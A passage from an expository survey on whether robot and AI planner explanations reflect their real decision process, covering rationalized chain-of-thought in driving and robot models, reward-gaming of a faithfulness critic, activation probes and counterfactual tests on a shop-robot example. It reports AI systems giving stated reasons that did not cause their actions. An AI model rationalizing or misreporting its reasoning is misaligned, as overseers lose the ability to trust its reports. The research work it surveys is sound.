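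With the name disguised, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 gave less correct explanations, though the judge rated them more concise and more helpful. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure, including correctness. This fits the idea that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had relied on memory and DeepSeek-R1 more on the data. But the differences were modest, and removing the name also removes context that a model could properly use. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues think their disguise may have been too weak to suppress what the models remembered. GPT-5 also judged its own answers, which may have raised its scores.

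A similar test for the shop robot would replace "theft" and "errand" with neutral labels such as "rule 1" and "rule 2", so that a language model couldn't rank the rules by the common view that stealing is wrong. The test would be most informative on planner C, which ranks the errand higher, because there the data conflict with common morality.

A language model may not use the relevant data it is given. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) gave models the state, the action, the rules of the simulation and each input's estimated influence on the choice. Experts scored the explanations from 0 to 2 for soundness (correct reasoning about the simulation) and for fidelity (citing the most influential inputs). An explanation that mentioned a simulated craft's tilt but left out its equally influential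 rotation would get 1 for fidelity. An explanation that leaves out a norm is similarly incomplete.

On Lunar Lander, GPT-4o averaged 1.05 out of 2 for soundness and 1.02 for fidelity. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 on both, but reached 1.90 and 1.81 after training on 500 examples for each simulation. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 2 on both without extra training. Stronger models may make fewer of these errors, although the test covered only 15 situations in each of two simple simulations.

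The scoring is flawed because it could penalize truthful explanations of bad choices. The prompt is to explain how the action helps the craft land safely, and an explanation that contradicts this goal scores 0 for soundness and therefore 0 for fidelity. If the program fired the wrong engine by mistake, a truthful explanation could score 0, while a rationalization that invented a benefit might score higher. The same pressure to rationalize exists when a robot has broken a norm and the prompt is to explain why its action was right.

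### Checking the sentence against the account

A designer can reduce errors by having a program select the facts and giving the model only those. If the shop robot's model were not given the budget, it would be less likely to cite a lack of money, though it could still draw on general knowledge to add a remark expressing concern for the shopkeeper. A stricter version inserts the names and ranking of the norms word for word and lets the model choose only the connecting words. The text reads more stiffly, and a wrong connecting word such as "because" can still present a side effect as a reason.

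A checker can split the model's answer into claims and look for each one in the account, as Ho and colleagues did. This catches additions but not omissions. The rewording that drops the errand rule scores 100 percent, because everything left in it is true. To catch the omission, the checker also has to look for each entry of the account in the answer.

The checker is often a language model too, and it can also make mistakes. Belouadah and colleagues had three models vote on each explanation, and the votes matched the experts' scores exactly in 76 percent of cases for soundness and 72 percent for fidelity. But of the explanations that the experts rated 1, the models identified only 1 of 12 for soundness and 3 of 20 for fidelity. They tended to give full marks to fluent explanations that got some factors right and left others vague or missing. They also rejected correct paraphrases, treating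 "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". They did better on blatant errors. When the researchers added explanations with planted mistakes, the models recognized 76 of 95 unsound ones.

A third check translates the sentence back into logic and compares the result with the original account. Fouilhé and colleagues use back-translation for questions, so that users can see how the system understood them before they read the answer. Applied to answers, it would expose the mismatch in the shop robot's own template, "I must leave the store while holding everything." A literal translation of that sentence is

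F (leave ∧ ∀o holding(o))

A program comparing this formula with the planner's item-by-item rule would find the difference.

Back-translation can lose anything the logic has no symbol for. The shop robot's logic has no term for sympathy, so a translator might drop the remark about the shopkeeper and report a perfect match. A language model used as the translator might also correct a faulty sentence by reading it as what the robot probably meant. If this translator made mistakes as often as the question translator did, it would misread about one answer in eleven. The table shows what each check would find in the shop example if the checker made no mistakes.

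| Fault | Comparing word counts | Looking up each claim | Translating back into logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped norm | Lower score, as for any shortening | Missed | Caught |
| Added motive | Slightly lower score | Caught | Missed if the logic has no symbol for it |
| Reversed priority | Little or no change | Caught | Caught |
| "Could not" for "chose not to" | Slightly lower score | Caught if the checker takes "couldn't" literally | Caught if the logic separates the two |
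| Invented alternative | Slightly lower score | Caught | Caught if the logic can express credit |

When the language model's rewording fails a check, the robot can use a template instead. The owner then gets a plainer answer with known content, but this works only if the check catches the error and a template exists for the question. The answer will also repeat any fault in the template, such as saying "It is not possible" about something that would only require giving up another goal.

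These checks compare the sentence with the structured account, so they don't test whether the account itself matches how the planner chose. If planner C's explainer assumes the standard norms, the checks will accept a sentence that ranks theft above the errand and reject one that gives C's real ranking.

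## When the planner is a neural network, does its written reasoning explain its action?

Some robots are controlled by a single neural network, called a vision-language-action model, that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. These robots have no written rules and no structured account for a language model to reword, but many recent models write a passage of reasoning before they move. The passage looks like a trace because the network writes it first and can use it when choosing the movement. If the network instead chooses the movement directly from the images, which it can also do, the passage is a rationalization written before the action.

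### How a robot learns to write before it moves

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) lists what such robots write: plans, subtasks, descriptions of motion and coordinates. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, split the process into two factors:

p(r, d | v, i) = p(r | v, i) · p(d | r, v, i)

Here r is the reasoning, d the decision, v the images and i the instruction. The second factor lets the decision depend on the reasoning, but also on the images and the instruction, so the formula holds whether or not the network uses its reasoning to decide.

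Ordinary training does not determine whether a network's actions depend on its written reasoning. Developers collect examples that each contain images, reasoning and a movement, then train the network to reproduce the reasoning and the movement. *Do What You Say* (2025) writes the training objective as a weighted sum of the error in the text and the error in the actions, and neither term measures whether the actions depend on the text.

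The example reasoning is often a post-hoc explanation, because human drivers leave no written reasons. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, gave GPT-4.1 a description of each traffic scene and the path the human driver then took, and had it explain the path. Foutter and colleagues did the same with Google's Gemini, and instructed it to present the driver's behaviour as a coherent response to the scene without mentioning that it had seen the path. If a driver cut a corner out of impatience, the network would learn to give a more acceptable reason instead of the real one.

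### Changing the text and watching the movement

Song and colleagues trained a network on about 50,000 driving examples. They then replaced the driving decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the network plan a path. The planning score fell only slightly, from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100.

The car's own speed, recent positions and route, which the network received as text, mattered far more. Without them, the network scored 54.56. A version that had them but received no images and wrote no reasoning scored 92.92. When the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion in the input, the planned path changed direction, but the written reasoning still correctly supported the original turn. They found this contradiction in every output they inspected.

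Lin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their network chose a navigation command, such as a direction to turn, and in a separate task drew a path to a target. When they replaced its reasoning with text that did not fit the scene, the F1 score for commands, which penalizes both missed and mistaken commands, fell from 72.14 to 11.84 percent. Reversing only the direction words in the network's own reasoning lowered it to 16.80 percent. Yet the average path error rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres with the substituted text, and to 1.88 with the reversed words.

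In both studies, then, the text hardly affected the path. But text can control a choice that it names outright. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot arm on tasks where only words identified the goal. They found that supplying correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to a wrong instruction. A driving network's text might therefore explain why the car turned left but not why it passed so close to a cyclist, which people are more likely to ask after a norm violation.

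The result for commands is also more about the conclusion of the reasoning than the reasons for it. A network that writes "there is a pedestrian on the left, so go right" may copy the word "right" into its command. Reversing that word shows that the command depends on it, but not that the network wrote it because of the pedestrian.

Lin and colleagues also trained a network to decide first and explain afterwards. Its command score was 74.50 percent, against 72.14 for a network that reasoned first and 73.49 for one with no reasoning. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the success rates were 69.2 percent for deciding first, 67.1 for reasoning first and 62.0 for no reasoning. They attribute the advantage over no reasoning to training, because learning to explain improves what the network extracts from images. An explanation written after the decision cannot have caused it. It could still describe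 the cause correctly, but nothing in the design ensures this, and these results give developers who want the best performance a reason to choose that design.

Reasoning before acting does not reliably help either. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports that when the effects of a robot's actions changed, a network that had learned its reasoning by imitation lost 32.0 percentage points of performance, and one without reasoning lost 31.6. Its remedy is further training that rewards the reasoning and actions together when the task succeeds.

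### From scene to path

Rewarding a network for success encourages what Foutter and colleagues call functional reasoning, which improves performance but need not be faithful. To show what faithfulness would add, they describe a car whose lane is blocked by a fallen tree. The network writes that the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed, and it changes lanes. If the reasoning is faithful, removing the tree should make the car continue straight.

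They divide the process into a chain:

| Step | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| o | Camera image and the car's motion | A tree across the lane |
| z₁ | Description of the scene | "A fallen tree blocks the lane; the next lane is clear" |
| z₂ | Justification | "The car must go round the tree" |
| z₃ | Manoeuvre: one label for speed, one for steering | Adapt speed; change lane left |
| a | Path: 24 positions over six seconds | A curve into the left lane |

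In the strictest form of faithfulness, each step depends only on the step before it. The test is an intervention. Someone overwrites step z_k with an alternative z′, the network writes any remaining steps, and the path must follow from the result:

p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, earlier steps) = E[p(a | z₃)]

The "do" marks the overwriting, and E is the average over whatever the network writes after z′. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the path must turn right, and the network must not be able to use the image to restore the original manoeuvre. Foutter and colleagues call a network that passes this test "mechanistically faithful". Behavioural faithfulness is weaker, because an observer can assess it from the network's outputs without overwriting anything.

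Taken literally, the mechanistic definition is too strict for a working car. Two labels cannot specify where the road bends, so the network has to use the image again to steer. The text would still explain the manoeuvre if the image could not make the network choose a different manoeuvre from the one in the text.

### Five checks and what they prove

Foutter and colleagues consider the intervention test impractical as a training target, so they replace it with five questions about each output:

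1. Does the scene description match the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the scene description?
3. Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the path also carry out the justification?

The fifth question identifies a path that fits a vague label but not the stated reason. An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five.

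If a network is mechanistically faithful and the judge never errs, every output is provably consistent. Each step comes from the one before it, so neighbouring steps agree. The justification can affect the path only through the manoeuvre, so the justification and the path agree as well.

The proof assumes that when one step produces another, the two agree in meaning, but they may not. Suppose a network detects a pedestrian who isn't there, generates text stating that one is crossing, and brakes because of that text. The text gives the true cause of the braking but fails the first check. After a norm violation, such an explanation would be valuable because it would show that the robot had misperceived the scene.

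The converse does not hold because, as Foutter and colleagues note, a network can compute its path without using the text and still write text that fits. Suppose a network, like Planner C in the shop example, leaves the watch behind only because it can handle just one item. It writes that there is money for one item, that taking the watch without paying would be theft, and that it will pay for the glasses and leave. It then does so. The output passes all five checks even though the stated reason for leaving the watch is false.

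### The 200-sample study

Before building anything, the researchers looked for signs that better reasoning accompanies better driving. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, Nvidia's driving model, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

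The later version's steering improved most reliably when its explanation was also the better one. But it often improved when both explanations failed to fit the scene, and even when the earlier version had the better explanation. A better path is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning, and Foutter and colleagues describe the link between the two as weak and inconclusive. The study compares the quality of text and driving without changing either, so it cannot show whether any particular path depended on its text.

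### Training against a critic

Their critic, Pinocchio, is a smaller vision-language model that estimates the probability that each pair of steps is consistent. Its training data came from 40,000 outputs that Gemini labelled, some with planted contradictions. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which weights consistent and inconsistent cases equally, was 87 percent overall. It was lowest, at 78 percent, on whether the justification followed from the scene.

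The researchers then used Pinocchio's scores as a reward, along with a reward for staying close to the human driver's path. The table shows results on about 20,000 German driving scenes after training on American ones. Gemini judged the consistency.

| Training | Path error | All five checks | Scene fits image | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
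| Reward for path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Reward for path and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

The paper's headline faithfulness gains of 4 and 18 percent are percentage-point differences in consistency between 61.4 and the two figures above it, 57.5 and 43.4. On American scenes, the smaller gain shrank to 2.4 points.

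All four networks passed the check between justification and manoeuvre at least 95 percent of the time. Most failures were mismatches between the text and either the image or the movement, so someone who read only the justification and the manoeuvre would find almost nothing wrong. The critic helped most with the movement, but it did less well than the third method at making scene descriptions fit the image.

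A network can earn Pinocchio's reward by changing its path to fit the text, or by changing the text to fit a path it was going to take anyway. Both raise the score, but only the first gives the text more influence over the movement. Gemini, which judges the score, also supplied the critic's training labels, so part of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts. The critic can still reliably reject bad explanations, such as one that describes braking while the car speeds up.

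Another test came closer to an intervention because it changed the image. The researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The network trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in both text and path, with the two properly connected, in 7.6 percent of cases. Alpamayo did so in 4.6 percent, which gives the reported 1.6-fold gain. With 66 scenes, that is about five successes against three, a difference that could easily be chance.

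Scored separately, the path of the network trained with Pinocchio was a suitable response to the hazard in 31.8 percent of cases, but its reasoning properly addressed the hazard in only 18.2 percent. In at least 13.6 percent of cases, therefore, the path was suitable but the reasoning was not. Even this network, which had the most consistent text, seems to have sometimes chosen its path from the image without relying on its written reasoning.

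### Reading the reason from inside the network

Researchers can look for such a route in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Mendi and Bent (2026, *Why2Speak*) did this for a text-only assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the decision from the activations. A probe that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

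Before the assistant wrote its reasoning, the probe scored 0.664, little better than the 0.631 scored by a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe's score stayed near that level through three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. When the researchers trained the same model to answer without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 before the model had written anything. The reasoning assistant therefore did not seem to be justifying a decision it had already made, although the probe found a modest early signal on full conversations.

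Each conversation had one of five built-in reasons for the assistant to speak, such as correcting a false fact or defining a term. Mendi and Bent used GPT-5 to classify the reason the assistant gave, and examined the 89 cases where it differed from the built-in one. The table shows how often the reason a probe read from the activations matched each of these two reasons. Guessing would match either one about 20 percent of the time.

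| When the probe read the activations | Matched the built-in reason | Matched the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| After the reasoning | 20.2% | 40.4% |

The second row may not be evidence of faithfulness, because by then the activations contain the text the assistant has just written, and the probe may be detecting that explanation. In the first row, the difference between the columns could be due to chance. Mendi and Bent conclude that the assistant constructs its stated reason while writing. This doesn't make the reason a rationalization, because the decision also forms during the writing. The categories are also unreliable, because two human annotators chose the same one for only 38 percent of the explanations.

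To test whether the written reasoning affected the decision, the researchers cut it off halfway, which changed 27.7 percent of decisions. Replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 percent. Much of the effect of cutting therefore came from disturbing the usual format, which pushed the assistant towards speaking up almost every time. The 12.6-point difference is better evidence that the content mattered, and it is modest. Without the filler test, the researchers would have overestimated how much the assistant relied on its reasoning.

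Mendi and Bent also tried rewarding faithfulness by giving the assistant a bonus for a correct decision if finishing its reasoning led to a different decision from cutting it short. The bonus did not make the assistant rely more on the content of its reasoning, probably because it could earn the bonus by relying only on the presence of some text. Pinocchio's reward measures something different but has a similar weakness, since a network can satisfy it without using its stated reasons.

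### Social robots that give reasons for speaking

Spitale, Nigro and Cross (2026), in *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction*, studied a similar decision with physical robots. Two robots joined 24 groups of students, 66 people in total, as they discussed how to divide the rooms and rent of a shared flat. At each turn, a language model decided whether a robot should speak and which one, and logged an explanation.

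The researchers sorted the 610 explanations into five themes. The most common were moving the group towards agreement (202), balancing participation (167) and pursuing goals of the negotiation, such as a fair price (152). The rest concerned keeping the conversation going or assessing its state. In some groups, one robot was assigned to challenge proposals. When the model's explanation concerned negotiation goals, it chose that robot 58 times and the other robot 29 times.

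The explanations thus bore some relation to what the robots did, but because the same model produced both, this is evidence only that they were consistent, not that the stated reasons caused the actions. Spitale and colleagues did not test faithfulness, and they avoid the word "reasoning" because they claim no access to the model's internal decision-making. If a robot explained an interruption by citing fairness, their data would show that such explanations are common, but not whether fairness prompted the interruption.

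### Evidence from language models in general

Evidence from language models gives little reason to trust written reasoning by default. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted flawed reasoning in the outputs of 12 open models on 7,186 problems. They counted a model as faithful on a problem if it met two conditions. Its reasoning and answer had to hold one position or openly explain any change, both with and without the planted text, and the planted text had to change its reasoning or answer. By this standard, 49.7 percent of outputs were unfaithful, often because the model returned to its original answer without explanation. Faithfulness had no significant link with accuracy after controlling for model and task. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on examples lowered the faithful share from 60 to 46 percent in one model family and from 61 to 51 percent in another. In Foutter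 and colleagues' cars, by contrast, a reward for the path alone raised consistency by about 16 points, so the effect of such training on a robot is hard to predict from language models.

### The missing norm conflicts

None of these studies tests a conflict between norms, although the driving studies include traffic rules and Foutter and colleagues' manoeuvre labels cover stopping at red lights and giving way. In the example of the fallen tree, the centre line is dashed, so the car may cross it. If the line were solid, the car would have to break a rule or wait behind the tree.

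Their chain has no separate place for a broken rule or for which rule takes priority, so only the free-text justification could mention either. The network learns to write that justification from examples that present whatever the driver did as a sensible response to the scene. A car trained this way might cross the solid line and explain that the next lane was clear. That explanation would pass all five checks without mentioning the violation.

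## How can a stated reason be tested by changing the planner's rules and inputs?

An explanation can fit everything a robot does and still give the wrong reason. A tester can check the stated reason more directly by treating it as a prediction. If the robot left the watch in the shop because of its theft rule, the same robot without that rule should have brought the watch home. The tester can change only the cited factor in a copy of the planner and let it plan again. If the choice changes, the factor is a difference-maker.

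A planner with written rules stores its norms, priorities and limits as entries that a programmer can edit to test a stated reason. For neural planners, testers have to overwrite written reasoning instead. Either intervention changes a possible cause and leaves the outcome open, so it can prove an explanation wrong, unlike the shopping robot's recomputed explanations, which force a different outcome.

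### Four changes to the shopping trip

All three shop robots replied that taking the watch unpaid would have broken a more important rule. Robot A's planner compares all plans, B's first deletes those involving theft, and C's ranks the errand above the rule against theft but handles only one item. The table shows what each robot does after a change, assuming it still chooses the glasses when there is a tie.

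| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the theft rule | Leaves with both | Leaves with both | Leaves with the glasses, perhaps unpaid |
| Allow two-item plans | No change | No change | Buys the glasses, takes the watch unpaid |
| Swap the ranks of the two rules | Buys the glasses, takes the watch unpaid | No change | No change |
| Add a top-priority rule to bring the watch, and price it beyond the robot's money | Buys the glasses, takes the watch unpaid | Buys the glasses, leaves the watch | Takes the watch unpaid, leaves the glasses |

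Deleting the theft rule supports the reply from A and B and refutes it for C. Allowing two-item plans then reveals C's actual reason. Swapping the ranks separates A from B because it tests the words "more important", which are true only of A. The first two changes don't separate them because the theft rule stops both.

The last change shows why this difference matters to an owner. A will steal if an order is important enough, and watching A and B in ordinary shops would not have revealed this. The watch's price has to rise in this test, or A and B would both buy the watch instead of the glasses. Once the watch is too expensive, A steals it to satisfy the new rule. B has already deleted every plan that would bring the watch home, so it breaks the new rule and buys the glasses. Because this test changes both the rule and the price, the tester should also raise the price alone, which leaves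 all three choices unchanged.

### Scoring the reasons

A tester can turn these results into a score. Let E be the set of factors that an explanation cites and D the set of difference-makers. Then

share of cited reasons that are difference-makers = |E ∩ D| / |E|

share of difference-makers that are cited = |E ∩ D| / |D|

Suppose A's robot says that it left the watch because taking it would have been theft and because the shop was about to close. Deleting the theft rule or providing more money changes the robot's choice, but moving the closing time does not. The explanation scores one half on the first measure because one of its two stated reasons, the closing time, made no difference. It scores one half on the second because it omits the lack of money, one of the two factors that did.

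The original reply cites the theft rule and its higher rank. If the tester also changes the rank, the budget and the item limit, the scores are as follows.

| Planner | Difference-makers | Cited reasons that made a difference | Difference-makers cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Theft rule, its rank, lack of money | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| B | Theft rule, lack of money | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| C | One-item limit | 0 of 1 or 2 | 0 of 1 |

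C scores zero whether or not the tester counts a rank that C's files don't contain, although C's first entry depends on that choice. B's reply is half true and gets half marks, the kind of graded verdict Jacovi and Goldberg asked for.

The second share depends heavily on the tester's list of factors. A lower price for the watch would also have let A buy both items. If the tester lists the price separately from the budget, A's share drops from two thirds to one half, although the explanation hasn't changed. If the tester doesn't think of the one-item limit, C has no difference-makers, and the second share is undefined.

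### Comparing many choices

A tester who can't edit the planner can still compare its explanations across many situations. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures for this, which Wachowiak and colleagues include in their survey of robot explanations. If f(x) is the choice in situation x and e(x) is the explanation, then

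consistency(x) = Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)]

sufficiency(x) = Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′]

where x′ is another situation of the kind the system meets in practice. Their example is a program that labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Consistency is the share of photographs explained by a zebra that get the same label. Sufficiency covers every photograph with a zebra in it, including those that the program explains by a baobab tree.

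For norms, let the choice be whether the robot takes anything without paying. The explanation is that it left an item behind because taking it unpaid would have broken a more important rule. This explanation applies whenever the robot can't afford everything. Suppose C makes 90 trips with money for one item and 10 with no money. On the 90 trips, it pays and gives this explanation. On the other 10, it steals an item and says that it had to bring something home. The explanation's consistency is 100 percent because C never gives it after stealing. Its sufficiency is 90 percent because it applied on all 100 trips, and C stole on 10 of them.

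Without those 10 trips, both measures would be 100 percent. Dasgupta and colleagues stress that the scores depend on the situations in the sample, and recommend checking explanations again wherever a system is used. For example, an explanation of an animal recognizer might reasonably leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia. B would score 100 percent on both measures even with the 10 extra trips, so they don't detect B's unused ranking.

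These measures don't solve the problem with surrogate models either. Dasgupta and colleagues show that when the explanation is a path through a decision tree, consistency and sufficiency are equal and measure how well the tree reproduces the original model's choices. On the trips with money for one item, a tree that tests for money and a tree that tests for an item in hand would therefore both score perfectly.

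The measures also need explanations that recur. In a test on film reviews, one explainer highlighted every word of each review, so no two explanations were the same. Its true consistency and sufficiency were both 1, but the estimates were 0 because the method counts any explanation that appears only once as zero. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if explanations never repeat, no finite sample can distinguish a perfect explainer from one that scores 0.5. A robot whose language model words each answer differently would cause this problem, so a tester should compare the structured accounts from which the sentences are generated.

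Even when explanations repeat, testing them can require a lot of data. With a decision tree of 2,048 leaves, the estimate took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9, although the true value was 1. Robots encounter norm conflicts too rarely to provide that many cases, unless a tester creates them in simulation.

Sufficiency also requires that someone can tell whether an explanation applies to a new case, which is usually possible when the explanation cites a norm. *DISCRET* (2024), which estimates treatment effects, reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

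### Explanations that state what would change the choice

A robot can build the test into its explanation by saying what would have changed its behaviour. Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, does this for a simulated robot looking for a goal it can't yet see. The robot repeatedly chooses which unexplored area to enter, and it estimates the cost of each option a as

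Q(a) = D + P · S + (1 − P) · [F + lowest Q among the remaining options]

D is the distance to the area, P is the chance that it leads to the goal, S is the expected travel from there if it does, and F is the travel needed to explore it and turn back if it doesn't. A neural network estimates P, S and F from camera images, and the robot picks the option with the lowest Q.

In Stein's introductory example, the robot enters a classroom and someone asks why it didn't follow the hallway. It answers that it would have done so if it had believed the classroom had a 10 percent chance of leading to the goal instead of 90, and the hallway 95 percent instead of 75. The program adjusts the network in small steps until the planner chooses the hallway and then reports how the estimates changed, so it has already run the intervention that the answer describes.

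To keep answers short, the program reports only the most important changes, such as the top four. But all the estimates come from one network, so adjusting it also shifts estimates that the answer leaves out. Stein argues that the explanation is still accurate, because adjusting the network until the reported estimates change by those amounts changes the choice. A listener would probably think the four changes are enough by themselves to change the choice. A tester could check whether they are by entering the four new values into the equation and leaving the others unchanged.

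Stein also tested whether the explanations could correct bad behaviour. In simulated university buildings, he took the 50 trips on which the robot did worst compared with a simple planner that treats unseen space as empty. At the start of the longest run of bad decisions on each trip, the program generated an explanation for the better option, and the robot kept the adjusted network. This succeeded on 37 trips when the program used four estimates and on 43 when it used all of them. The average distance fell from 124 to about 93 in both cases, compared with 85 for the simple planner. The method failed when the adjustments stalled before the choice changed or produced impossible values, such as a negative cost.

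These results are good evidence that the estimates control the robot's choices, but weaker evidence that the estimates mean what they appear to mean. Stein warns that training for good performance may teach the robot to overestimate some chances so that it doesn't miss a route. The explanation "I believed the classroom had a 90 percent chance" would then match the computation but mislead people about what the robot had learned from its camera.

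Listeners can also choose which change to test. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes a driving planner that accepts questions such as "What if vehicle 1 had stopped?" and answers them using trajectories in which that vehicle stopped. An owner could similarly ask the shopping robot what it would have done if it had no money.

### When either of two reasons is enough

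Suppose a programmer adds C's one-item limit to planner B without changing the budget. Removing the theft rule no longer makes the robot bring the watch home, because the limit still prevents it. Raising the limit doesn't either, because B still deletes plans that involve theft. Neither factor is a difference-maker, so an explanation that correctly cites the theft rule scores zero. The same can happen when a robot has both a moral and a practical reason for refusing a request.

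Lawyers call the single-change test the "but-for" test and know it has this weakness. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with two factories that discharge waste into a lake at the same time. Either discharge alone would have cut off a village's drinking water. The village would still have lost its water if only one factory had discharged waste, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

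The simplest repair is to change both factors together. Krarup and colleagues' system does something similar for a plan that contains two inherently bad actions. Either action alone makes the plan impermissible, so removing only one doesn't help. The system lists every sufficient reason and finds the smallest set of facts that includes at least one fact from each reason, called a minimal hitting set. Here the set contains both actions, and avoiding both would make the plan permissible.

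Joint changes take a lot of work to test. With 20 candidate factors, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. Many of the combinations that change the planner's choice also include irrelevant factors. For example, deleting the theft rule, raising the item limit and moving the closing time would together make the robot bring the watch home, but moving the closing time contributes nothing. A tester should therefore keep only combinations that no longer change the choice when any one factor is left out.

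Another approach divides the credit among the factors. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining refused loans. It starts from the profile of an approved applicant, switches factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. For the modified planner B, a tester would start with neither obstacle and add them one at a time. The first obstacle added keeps the watch in the shop and the second changes nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives the theft rule and the item limit half the credit each.

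### When one reason acts first

Equal credit may still be wrong, depending on how the programmer wrote the modified planner B. If the program runs both checks on every plan, the theft filter and the item limit both reject the plan of leaving with two items. If it runs the theft filter first and checks the limit only on the remaining plans, the filter alone rejects that plan. Both versions make the same choice after every change to the rules, the budget or the limit, so these changes can't show which version is in use.

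In a variation on the lake example, the first factory's waste has already pushed pollution to the threshold when the second factory starts production a few hours later. Sarmiento and colleagues use the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright introduced. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Both factories are causes when they discharge together, but if one discharges first, only that factory is a cause, because the other's waste comes too late to cut off the water.

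The NESS test identifies the theft rule, and not the item limit, when applied to the version of B that filters first. But it requires more access than the original test, because the tester has to learn from the trace or the program's code which check rejected the plan.

A different repair, based on the Halpern–Pearl account of causation, is to hold some other events fixed while changing the suspected cause. In the version of B that filters first, the item limit rejected no two-item plan. The tester can delete the theft rule and keep the limit inactive, as it was in the original run. B then leaves with both items, so the theft rule counts as a cause.

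Sarmiento and colleagues object that holding events fixed can describe a world that breaks its own laws, and that versions of the account differ on what a tester may hold fixed. The first objection matters less for software, because a programmer can force one step of a program to return a chosen value. The second still applies, so testers have to say which steps they held fixed and why.

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), Nashed, Goldman and colleagues apply Halpern and Pearl's definitions to the planner's own computation. Their variables include the chosen action, the rewards, the probability of each outcome and the value of each state, linked by the equations the planner solves. A set of variables is an actual cause if it meets Halpern and Pearl's conditions and no smaller subset of it does.

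They build two separate causal models. One keeps the robot's policy fixed and changes a feature of the current situation to test how that feature affected the action. The other changes the rewards or probabilities and solves for a new policy to test their effect. Testing norms requires the same distinction. If the shopping robot follows a stored policy, editing the theft rule doesn't change its actions until the planner runs again, and a tester who forgot this would wrongly conclude that the rule didn't matter.

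### Ties and random searches

When plans tie, an irrelevant change can look like a cause. Suppose A breaks ties by list order, and deleting a rule about noise happens to move the watch to the top of the list. The robot now buys the watch, so the noise rule appears to have affected the choice.

Keeping the order fixed prevents this error. A more general solution is to look at all the plans that tie for best, not just the one the robot picked. With the theft rule in place, C leaves something behind in every best plan. Deleting the rule adds best plans in which C takes the glasses or the watch without paying, but C still leaves something behind in each of them. The theft rule therefore made no difference to whether C came home with both items, however the planner breaks ties.

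Two runs of a random search can also differ by chance alone. The usual solution is to use the same random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices, for both runs. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes the same principle for chance events in the world. Counterfactual inference infers which values of the unobserved random factors fit what happened, then applies the change while keeping those values.

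Fixing the seed may not make two runs comparable if the change alters the search. Deleting the theft rule gives the planner more plans to examine, so it uses its random numbers at different points, and the two runs soon have little in common. The tester can then repeat both versions with many seeds. If the robot left the watch in 95 of 100 runs with the rule and in 20 of 100 without it, the rule clearly affects the robot's choice in general. These figures would not prove that the rule decided the choice in the run the owner asked about.

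### Changes the planner can't handle

A change may also alter the choice by breaking the planner. Suppose the programmer raises C's limit to two items, but C's model of the world doesn't describe carrying two things at once. The robot might then stay at home because the planner returned an error, which wouldn't explain why it made the original trip.

Learned planners have this problem more often, because they can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. Shanklin and colleagues note that tests that remove features often create such inputs. Impossible values can also arise inside the planner, as the negative costs did in Stein's experiment.

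Testers can reduce the risk by choosing changes that could occur in normal use. Lowering a rule's rank is safer than deleting the rule if the program depends on it being present, and giving the robot enough money for both items is safer than giving it an unlimited budget. A comparable change that should have no effect is a useful control. If editing a rule about noise disrupts the robot's behavior as much as editing the theft rule does, testers learn little about theft.

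### Difference-makers that aren't reasons

A flat battery, a closed shop or a broken arm would also have changed what the robot brought home. Nobody would expect an explanation to mention that the battery was charged, but each such factor on the tester's list means that the explanation cites a smaller share of the factors that make a difference.

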